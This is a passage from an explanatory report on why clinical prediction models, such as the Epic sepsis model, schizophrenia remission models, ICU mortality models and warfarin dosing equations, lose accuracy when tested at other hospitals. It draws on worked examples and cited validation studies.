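| 400 | 2,667 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

A hospital that tests a score on 30 relapses could easily reject a good score or accept a bad one. The smallest of the 14 aneurysm studies had 60 patients, 11 of whom recovered poorly. The model's AUC was 0.75, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.91, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a poor model from an excellent one.

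### A later year, another hospital, another kind of care

The least demanding test uses Hospital A's patients from a later year. It can show whether the score has become less accurate over time, but the laboratory, doctors and record system are mostly the same. A test at Hospital B changes all three. The test of eCARTv5 outside Illinois was of this second kind, since the tool was still used on hospital wards and only the location changed.

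Moving a model to another kind of care is usually harder still. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, give the example of a model built on adults in Manchester hospitals to predict cardiovascular disease. Testing it in all UK hospitals shows whether it works across a wider group that includes the original one. Testing it on people who visit their general practitioner shows whether it works in a separate population. Ploddi and colleagues use "transportability" only for the second case, but many other researchers use it for both.

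Randomly splitting one hospital's patients into training and test sets is not external validation. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of 80 studies that applied AI to antibiotic resistance, found that 8.8% of them mislabeled a random split as external validation.

### Why the spread between sites matters more than the average

Researchers should report discrimination, calibration and net benefit separately for each site. Suppose three other hospitals each test the relapse score on 1,000 patients. At each hospital, the score flags 300 patients and predicts 150 relapses in total.

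| Hospital | AUC | Relapses | Flagged patients who relapse | Observed-to-expected ratio | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.73 | 150 | 84 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.74 | 80 | 52 | 0.53 | −0.010 |
| D | 0.72 | 220 | 120 | 1.47 | 0.075 |

Together the three hospitals had 450 relapses against 450 predicted, so the pooled ratio is 1. But Hospital C would do better to treat nobody than to follow the score, because 248 of its 300 flagged patients would take the drug needlessly. Hospital D benefits from the score, but 14% of the patients it leaves untreated relapse. None of this can be seen from the AUCs. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for studies with several sites, cites a real heart disease model that overestimates risk by very different amounts in different settings.

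With more sites, researchers can estimate how the model would do at one they haven't tested. The usual summary is a prediction interval:

> average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the model's true performance between sites, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites. If ten hospitals have an average AUC of 0.72 and τ is 0.04, the standard error is 0.04/√10, or about 0.013, and t is about 2.3. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.69 to 0.75, but the prediction interval for an eleventh hospital runs from 0.62 to 0.82. Testing at 100 more hospitals would bring SE close to zero but would not reduce τ. The prediction interval is the relevant one for a hospital considering buying the score, because that hospital would be the eleventh.

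In the aneurysm studies, the model had an AUC of 0.77 after internal validation and averaged 0.74 across the 14 outside tests, which ranged from 0.52, about the same as chance, to 0.84. That average and spread imply a prediction interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.91. Calibration varied at least as much. Among 433 patients in Utrecht, the odds of a poor recovery were about a third of what the model predicted, whereas in a Columbia University registry they were about 1.6 times the prediction. A team that had run only one of these tests could have concluded that the model was good or that it was nearly useless, depending on the test.

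A model can perform well on average but poorly at some providers. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, it predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. If most of that uncertainty comes from real differences between the studies, the ratio in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 3.

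de Winkel and colleagues got their 14 results by leave-one-site-out testing, the method that Takada and colleagues used on English general practices, leaving out each study in turn. It is a cheap way to see the spread, but it tests a recipe more than a product. Each round builds a slightly different model, and the final one, built on all the data, has no site left to be tested on. Sites that share a dataset have often agreed on definitions too, so they may be more alike than the next hospital will be.

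Training on several sources doesn't remove the problem. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers combined models from five American healthcare databases, leaving out one database at a time and testing the combined model on it. The combined models ranked new patients better, but their predicted risks were still poorly calibrated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and this kind of variation is a good reason to take that title literally.

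### Five schizophrenia trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) did the most to weaken the common assumption that a model which passes cross-validation in a large trial will do nearly as well elsewhere. It used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, all funded by the drug company Janssen, with 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of schizophrenia, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. All five randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale.

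Chekroud and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the 1,513 patients with data after four weeks would be in remission by then. Of these patients, 34% met a standard definition of remission. The model had 217 inputs, including age, psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood and urine tests, the assigned treatment, and combinations of treatment with the other inputs. The researchers used an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the effects of weak predictors and drops some of them, and tuned it by repeated ten-fold cross-validation.

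They reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses. At Hospital A, the relapse score has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 75%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.675.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
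| Cross-validation within the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement and with a random forest instead of the elastic net. The failure is more worrying because the trials were more alike than ordinary hospitals are.

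The abstract's claim that the models had high accuracy within their own trials fits only the 0.72 on the training patients. Accuracy had already fallen to 0.60 in cross-validation, so most of the total drop to 0.54 was ordinary overfitting. Moving to a new trial accounted for only the last six points, but that loss still matters because it was more than half of the margin over chance in cross-validation.

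The study also asked only whether a model could predict who would be well after four weeks, which is easier than treatment selection.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the patients may have differed too much between trials, since schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models barely transferred even between the most similar trials. The three successes among the 20 pairs were all between adult trials, and they didn't hold up consistently under other definitions of improvement. Second, the trials may not have collected the right data, or enough of it. For example, they lacked information on patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier work. Third, outcomes may depend too much on context, such as how a trial recruits patients, and a model can't learn the effect of something that is the same for everyone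 in its training data.

### What later work has found

In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that 217 inputs were too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials of two related antipsychotics, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues had used. They drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result.

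With 33 inputs (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), a random forest had an average balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of random noise lowered it to 0.53. With 184 noise columns, the elastic net fell from 0.58 to 0.54, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had reported. Too many uninformative inputs could therefore explain the failure even if the trials did not differ, although Hieronymus and colleagues accept that differences between trials may have contributed.

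Hieronymus and colleagues' better models transferred to new trials. A combination of five methods, trained on 4,384 patients, scored 0.63 on patients from the same pool and 0.68 on three trials not used in training. When they left out one trial at a time, 16 of the 18 results fell within the range expected for random samples of that size. These scores may be slightly too high, because they chose the 33 inputs partly for their promise in earlier analyses. The models may also have relied on the trivial fact that patients who start close to the remission cut-off are more likely to cross it. The researchers call the results "far from being clinically useful".

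Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, ran a harder test. They built one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. The groups differed greatly: 31% of the first and 68% of the second were in remission after three months. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was still 63.5% and 65.7% in these tests.

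The rest of their results are less encouraging. The predicted chances of remission differed from the observed frequencies by 16 to 18 percentage points on average, whereas 10 or less generally counts as good calibration. The models also predicted how ill patients would be after three months much better than how much they would improve, with correlations in the outside tests of at least 0.4 for severity and at most 0.2 for percentage improvement. Much of the apparent success may be because people who start out very ill tend to remain more ill than others.

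Models can transfer well when the task is easier than forecasting how patients will respond to treatment. Richter and colleagues trained a five-input model to estimate how depressed someone is now, from facts such as their current functioning and personality scores. They trained it on 366 hospital patients with depression and tested it on nine outside samples from clinics, research studies and the general population. The correlation between predicted and actual severity ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 across the nine samples.

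Some models of this kind did transfer, so the schizophrenia result doesn't apply to all of them. Those that did were mostly a little better than chance, and they would misclassify about a third of patients.

### How rarely researchers run the test

Researchers have developed hundreds of models that warn of deterioration in intensive care patients. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviewed 572 studies of these models, published up to December 2023, and found that only 84 (14.7%) had tested a model at a hospital that played no part in its development. The share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022.

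In the tests that did take place, the AUC fell by an average of 0.037, with an interval of 0.027 to 0.052. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140. When a study had compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal validation, and this selection may explain part of the average fall.

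These averages probably understate the difficulty of moving to a new hospital. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 70 of the 84 studies, and 36 studies used nothing else, so many of the "new" hospitals came from the same well-studied databases. The reviewers could also compare only AUCs. In a 2019 sepsis prediction competition they describe, the AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but acting on the predictions there would have been worse than having no predictions.

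Dementia models are also seldom tested on outside data. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* examined three earlier reviews and found external validation in 19 of 112 articles. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* covers 62 studies that predict which people with mild memory problems will develop dementia. Of these, 47 only developed a model, and 55 used the same research dataset. *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the AUC was lower in eight of 11 studies that tested models on outside data.

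*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found that 7.6% of 264 studies had independent external validation. Only ten of those 20 or so studies gave figures that can be compared with the original result, so how much performance dropped in external validation is mostly unknown. For antibiotic resistance, 45% of 80 studies were externally validated, but the reviewers deliberately favoured such studies when choosing which to appraise.

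### How similar the patients are

Two 2026 papers argue that even a completed external validation is easy to misread, because the result depends heavily on how closely the new patients resemble the original ones. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict whether bowel cancer that has spread to the liver will return after surgeons remove it. The patients came from six academic hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan.

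For each pair of hospitals, the researchers measured how different the patients were with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two groups have the same mix of characteristics and outcomes and grows as the groups differ more. They compared it with the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The calibration error tended to be larger when the hospitals differed more. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

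They then looked only at how often the cancer came back. Models from hospitals with recurrence rates close to the new hospital's were better calibrated there, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74, and gave more net benefit. The researchers concluded that success at one or two outside hospitals may only mean that those hospitals happened to resemble the first one.

This finding is partly built into the method. A model's average prediction roughly matches the event rate where it was built, so the model will be badly calibrated almost by definition wherever the rate is very different. This happened to the relapse score at Hospital C, where 8% of patients relapsed instead of 15%. The evidence is also limited, because six hospitals make at most 30 pairs, and the pairs overlap. Comparing event rates is still useful, because a hospital can check its own rate against the developer's before testing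 the model. A large gap is a warning, but a matching rate guarantees little, since the model may still give the wrong patients a high risk.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compare individual patients instead of whole hospitals. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to rebuild it, on the original hospital's data. The network makes larger errors on records unlike those it was trained on, so researchers can use the error to measure how unusual a new patient is. They can then split the patients at a new hospital into those who resemble the original ones and those who don't, and test the model on each group. The original hospital can send out the trained network without sharing any patient's record.

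One study used an autoencoder to rate how similar new patients were to those a model was trained on. It tested this on Dutch registry data, with models that predict death after heart valve replacement through a blood vessel. In several cases the overall result looked poor, but after accounting for patients' characteristics, the model did as well for some groups as in internal validation. In others the overall result looked acceptable but hid a clinically important failure in one group. The method uses only what is in the record. If two hospitals treat patients with identical records differently, the autoencoder will rate the new hospital's patients as similar even though the predictions may be wrong for them.

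Similarity changes what a reader should conclude from an external validation:

| Result | New patients much like the original ones | New patients quite different |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The model's accuracy was real, but nobody knows how it would do elsewhere | Strong evidence that it transfers, though only to patients like these |
| Poor | A serious warning, even for the hospital that built it, because the model may be overfitted | The model may still work where it was built, but this hospital shouldn't use it unchanged |

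If Hospital E wants to use the relapse score, it should therefore ask for each hospital's results and look for a hospital with a similar relapse rate and similar patients. If about 8% of Hospital E's patients also relapse, Hospital C's result would be a better guide than the average of all three. If none of the tested hospitals is much like Hospital E, the published results can't show how well the score would work there, and it will have to test the score on its own patients. Some researchers think this local testing should replace external validation altogether.

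## Why models built at one provider fail at another

If the relapse score fails when Hospital E tests it on its own patients, the remedy depends on the cause. Converting mismatched laboratory units takes an afternoon, but it won't help if the hospital's patients are so ill that those who will relapse look much like those who won't.

Most of the evidence on why models fail at a new provider comes from models that warn of sepsis or death in hospital patients. These models predict risk and don't choose treatments, so they show how risk predictions go wrong but not how predictions of treatment benefit would. The main exception is a pair of warfarin dosing trials.

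### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, built a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic fitted the model, a logistic regression, to records from three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at Michigan Medicine, which was not one of the three, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 18% of the hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients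 to find one case. It also added little to what doctors already knew, because it flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.63 from the 2021 study, which defined sepsis differently. Still, the first version did fairly well at one system and poorly at another, which suggests that its failure had as much to do with the hospitals as with the model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

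### Different patients and a different event rate

The simplest cause of failure is that the outcome is more common or less common at the new provider. Suppose Hospital B has a relapse rate of 5%, rather than the same rate as Hospital A as in the earlier example. In one sense the score works as well as before, because it still flags 60% of patients who relapse and leaves 75% of the others unflagged.

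| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who relapse | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged, and relapse | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged, and don't relapse | 210 | about 238 |
| Share of flagged patients who relapse | 30% | 11% |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 20% | 0.0375 | −0.029 |

If Hospital B used the score, it would give the drug needlessly to eight patients for every one who needed it. At the 20% threshold, at most four are acceptable, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody. The problem would not show up in the AUC, because the score ranks patients just as well as it did at Hospital A.

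With sensitivity and specificity fixed, the net benefit depends only on the relapse rate p:

> net benefit = 0.60p − 0.25(1 − p) × 0.25

The benefit of using the score is zero at a relapse rate of about 9%, and above about 32%, treating everyone is better than using the score. The score is therefore worth using only at hospitals with relapse rates between those two figures.

The predicted risks are too high at Hospital B because they include Hospital A's higher relapse rate. The overall odds of relapse are 15 to 85 at Hospital A and 5 to 95 at Hospital B, about 0.30 times as high. A patient's details change these odds by the same factor at both hospitals, so a score of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 at Hospital A but only 0.075 at Hospital B, a real risk of about 7%. To treat only patients with a real risk of 20% or more, Hospital B would have to raise the cut-off to about 46%.

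A lower relapse rate doesn't always cause this problem. If Hospital B's patients relapse less often because they are younger and have had fewer earlier relapses, the score accounts for that and gives them lower risks, which may well be accurate. But if the reason is missing from the record, such as better housing or an earlier diagnosis, the score predicts too many relapses. The observed-to-expected ratio is then far from 1, even though the AUC is normal. At Hospital B, the score would predict about 140 relapses per 1,000 patients, so the ratio would be about 0.36.

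Case mix can also make a model worse at ranking patients by risk, because some groups of patients are harder to tell apart. A 2023 research letter compared the first Epic model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The letter suggests that sepsis is hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems. The comparison can't show which of the three hospital features matters most, because it covered only nine hospitals and the features are likely to occur together.

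Differences between departments of a single hospital fit this explanation. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, had a consistent association across the nine departments. Patient numbers may explain part of the difference, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results. But a high white cell count is clearly weaker evidence of infection in a ward where many patients have one for other reasons.

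Models moved between hospitals can lose little performance on average while some lose much more. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained a model at each of ten US hospitals to predict death in intensive care, then tested each one at the others. The median AUC at the other hospitals was 0.801, about 0.02 lower than at the hospital of origin. The model from the hospital with the most patients lost a median of 0.087 in AUC. The median calibration slope was 0.853, so the predicted risks were usually too extreme. Overfitting could cause some of this, since each model was trained on about 1,500 patients.

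Singh and colleagues also compared how often the models missed deaths among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as a single group, and among all other patients. The miss rates differed by a median of about nine percentage points, and neither the AUC nor the calibration slope showed which models had the largest gaps.

### Different instruments, codes and units

The same number in a patient's record can mean different things at two providers. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, and European ones in micromoles per litre. A normal value is about 1 in the first unit and about 88 in the second. If nobody converts the values, a model built on American data will treat a normal European result as a sign of severe kidney failure.

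Smaller errors are harder to notice and can last for years. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) mentions models trained on body mass index measured by staff, which hospitals then run on heights and weights reported by patients. It also notes that scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, can depend on who does the rating, and that a software update can change an imaging system's output.

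Hospitals can record the same information differently, which causes problems when researchers combine their data. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) used one database from a single US hospital and another from more than 200. Pike dropped the Glasgow Coma Scale from every model because the databases coded it differently. Pike also removed ventilator information from the models that were moved between databases, because no definition of a period on a ventilator fitted both. A hospital that buys a finished model can't drop an input. It has to find the nearest local equivalent, and a wrong match may still produce plausible numbers.

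A model can perform worse at another hospital even when the same software built the models at both. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) describes a program that prepared the data and trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at each of three German hospitals. In live use, the models had an average AUC of 0.942 on the day of discharge, close to the 0.948 they had achieved on past records. When the researchers ran each hospital's live data through the other hospitals' models, the average fell to 0.863. The model design was the same everywhere, so it can't explain the loss. Differences in patients or diagnosis codes could, but the study doesn't separate the two. Sun works for Dedalus Healthcare, the company behind the study, which has a commercial interest in training models locally.

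This kind of fault usually appears in the inputs before it affects the predictions. One variable has a different average or spread at the new hospital while the others look similar, or its values jump on the day the laboratory replaces a machine. The most reliable check is to send the same blood samples to both laboratories.

### When staff order tests

Hospital records reflect what doctors and nurses suspect. A doctor who thinks a patient looks septic orders a lactate test and a blood culture, which checks for bacteria in the blood. A model trained on these records can raise its estimate of the patient's risk because the tests were ordered, hours before any result arrives. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone on arrival, a lactate order does not indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis.

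The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on such signs that staff already suspected sepsis. Across 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

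| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The model therefore looked excellent when it could use information that arrived after the diagnosis, but did no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. The last figure is probably too low, because Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score recorded before the cut-off, and patients treated within hours of admission had much less time to reach a high score than patients who stayed for days without sepsis. The record also contains less data that early. But even if the true figure were somewhat higher, doctors would have learned little from the alerts.

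Whether to let a model use the timing of tests at all is less settled. Pike trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients at one hospital to predict death from the first 48 hours of data. The simplest used mainly the latest value of each measurement. Another added trends over time, and a third added how often and when staff had taken the measurements. These were the AUCs:

| Inputs | Same hospital, later years | 204 other hospitals |
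|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in heart rate or blood chemistry improved predictions everywhere, but the timing and frequency of measurements improved them only at the hospital where the model was trained. When every hospital counted equally, adding timing and frequency made predictions slightly worse at the other hospitals. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if measurement habits differ between hospitals.

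Pike then did the reverse and trained models on the multi-hospital database. Timing and frequency now improved predictions both at hospitals left out of training and at the original hospital. This held when the training group was cut to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals seems to have mattered more than the number of patients. A model trained on data from hospitals with different habits can learn which patterns reflect concern in most places.

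In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue against the usual advice to discard information about when tests are ordered. They trained models on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, for whom staff order tests differently. On the weekend patients, models that ignored the timing of tests did worse than one that learned the timing and the risk of death together. Moving from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is a much smaller change than moving to another hospital, since the laboratory, the protocols and many of the doctors stay the same. Timing may therefore be useful information that still causes errors when a model has been trained at only one hospital.

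A hospital can check for this cause by repeating Kamran's analysis on its own records. If the AUC falls sharply when analysts exclude predictions made after staff had acted, the model was relying largely on signs that staff had already acted.

### Different definitions of the outcome

Two hospitals can also disagree about which patients had the event. Epic trained its first model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, told the University of Michigan that departments and hospitals bill differently, and that the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team instead defined sepsis by clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis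 wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

The effect of the sepsis definition is easier to judge when the model and patients stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of Epic's second model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, then scored the same predictions against three official definitions.

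| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis shifted the AUC by up to 0.09. Epic's and Michigan's AUCs for Epic's first model differed by 0.13 to 0.20, so the definition could plausibly explain much of that gap, though the 0.09 comes from a study of a different model. That model's AUC was highest under the SEP-1 definition, although the team had trained it to predict Sepsis-3. A vendor could therefore choose a definition that raises its AUC without misreporting any numbers.

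Definitions also change over time. Butler and colleagues note that covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded the earliest cases as pneumonia or acute lung failure.

Finding a mismatch between a new hospital's codes and the developer's definition of an event requires reading patients' notes. If staff check 50 randomly chosen records against that definition and find events that the codes missed, the model's apparent false alarms may be real cases.

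### Different treatment, and the warfarin trials

A prognostic model predicts what will happen to a patient under the care its training patients received. Suppose Hospital F gives a stronger maintenance treatment to everyone with two or more earlier relapses, and that this halves their risk. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% then has an actual risk of 20%, but only while the stronger treatment continues. The score looks badly calibrated only in the patients whom Hospital F treats differently, which suggests that the difference in treatment explains the error.

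Treatment-selection and dosing tools have another weakness, because their benefit depends on the care they replace. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding, and the right dose varies widely between people. Doctors monitor it with the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Two trials published in 2013 tested equations that set a patient's first doses from clinical information and variants in two genes. The equations were ordinary formulas, not machine learning, but they had the same purpose as newer dosing algorithms.

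The EU-PACT trial randomised 455 patients in the United Kingdom and Sweden. Over 12 weeks, those on gene-based doses spent 67.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 60.3% in the control group, according to *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases*. The COAG trial, which randomised 1,015 patients in the United States, found no difference over four weeks.

One reason is probably that the trials used different control groups. *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* explains that EU-PACT's control patients started on a standard dosing schedule, whereas COAG's received doses from an equation that used clinical facts such as age. Genetic information could therefore add much less in COAG. A hospital that already adjusts doses carefully should expect a result closer to COAG's, however well the gene-based equation worked in Europe.

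The trials' patients also differed. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that 99% of EU-PACT's patients were white, while 27% of COAG's were African American. Black patients in COAG who received gene-based doses spent less time in the target range than those dosed with the clinical equation, probably because the gene-based algorithms left out some genetic variants. *Cardiovascular precision medicine* lists five, and their omission makes the algorithms considerably less useful in patients of African ancestry. If a patient carries an omitted variant that slows the breakdown of warfarin, the algorithm sets the dose for normal breakdown, which is too high.

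A third trial, GIFT, helps to separate the two explanations. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes it as a trial of 1,597 patients having hip or knee replacements, 91% of them white, with a clinical equation in the control group, as in COAG. Gene-based dosing still did better. The choice of control therefore can't be the whole explanation for COAG's result, and the mix of patients becomes a more likely part of it. But GIFT also tested an extra gene, continued gene-based dosing for 11 days instead of five, and counted bleeding and clots among its outcomes, so these differences may also help explain why the trials' results differed.

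The warfarin trials are more relevant to precision medicine than the sepsis studies because they were randomised and tested a treatment decision. They also show that a trial in a uniform population can miss failures in other groups. EU-PACT included almost no Black patients, so it could not have detected that the equation worked poorly for them.

### Shortcuts specific to a site

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome at one provider for reasons unrelated to the illness. Suppose Hospital A's pharmacy lists one anti-sickness drug under two codes, and only the specialist clinic, which sees the worst cases, uses the second. The model learns to associate the second code with a high risk of relapse. The association also holds for Hospital A patients whose records were kept out of training, because the clinic's habits apply to them too. At a hospital where every department uses the second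 code, the model rates far too many patients as high risk.

Shortcuts are hard to prove directly from health records, because a shortcut looks like any other useful predictor until the model is used at another provider. Indirect evidence suggests that flexible models pick up more shortcuts. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) built models to predict death, length of stay and readmission in intensive care, some on data from Dresden and others on a US database, and tested each on patients from the other source. Simple and moderately complex models lost significantly less accuracy than the most complex ones.

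Bohlen and colleagues used a type of model that shows, as a curve, how each input changes the prediction. Some curves reflected the same physiology at both hospitals, while others reflected how a particular hospital collects its data. Inspecting these curves is the best available check before any outcome data arrive. If a drug code or ward number with no medical meaning strongly affects the prediction, the hospital should ask what it stands for. However, the evidence covers only two sources of data, and the researchers also found that complex models do best when a hospital has a large amount of its own data to train them on.

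### Different staffing and a different response

A model can predict equally well at two hospitals but help fewer patients at one of them. Hospital A's plan assumes that flagged patients take the add-on drug. If the drug prevents a third of relapses, treating the 90 flagged patients who would otherwise relapse prevents 30. Suppose a nurse at Hospital A phones patients every week to manage their side effects, and Hospital F has no such nurse. If half of Hospital F's patients stop the drug early and get no benefit, the same flags prevent only 15 relapses. The model's AUC, calibration and net benefit would be the same at both hospitals.

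Staffing also affects what data the model receives. The second Epic model can't produce a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is ready. Wong and colleagues found that the share of sepsis cases that began in that hour with no blood count ready ranged from 9.8% at Emory Healthcare to 30.1% at Michigan. The model couldn't produce a usable warning for those patients, and faster laboratory work would help them more than a better algorithm.

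A care team's response to an alert can work well even when the model's predictions don't transfer. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) followed a children's sepsis model in two emergency departments of one US health system. The model was less accurate there than the vendor had reported, which the study attributes to local workflow, record-keeping and patients. When the score passed a threshold, the nurse saw an alert and the team met briefly to decide whether the child had sepsis. After this process was introduced, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, and first fluids came about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could easily be chance. The study compared an earlier period with a later one, so other changes in care may explain some of the gain, but a team that has to assess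 a child together may well act faster even when the alert is mediocre.

A model's measured accuracy becomes harder to interpret once staff respond to its predictions. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as septic only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alert may prompt both, so that a doubtful prediction is counted as correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second model replaced the first, which is reassuring, but the first model was already sending alerts at all four sites. An effective response makes a model look less accurate, because an event that staff prevent is counted as a false alarm.

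### A model that transferred: Sepsis Watch

Some models perform well at providers other than the one that built them. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on records from 2014 and 2015 and has run it since November 2018. The model reads vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and medical history as they accumulate. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, and found AUCs ranging from 0.906 to 0.960.

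Those figures are as good as Duke's own. The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives AUCs from 0.83 to 0.94 for earlier tests at Duke. It also reports what happened when each department set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Emergency department | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 23.1% |
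| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 16.3% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 20.1% |

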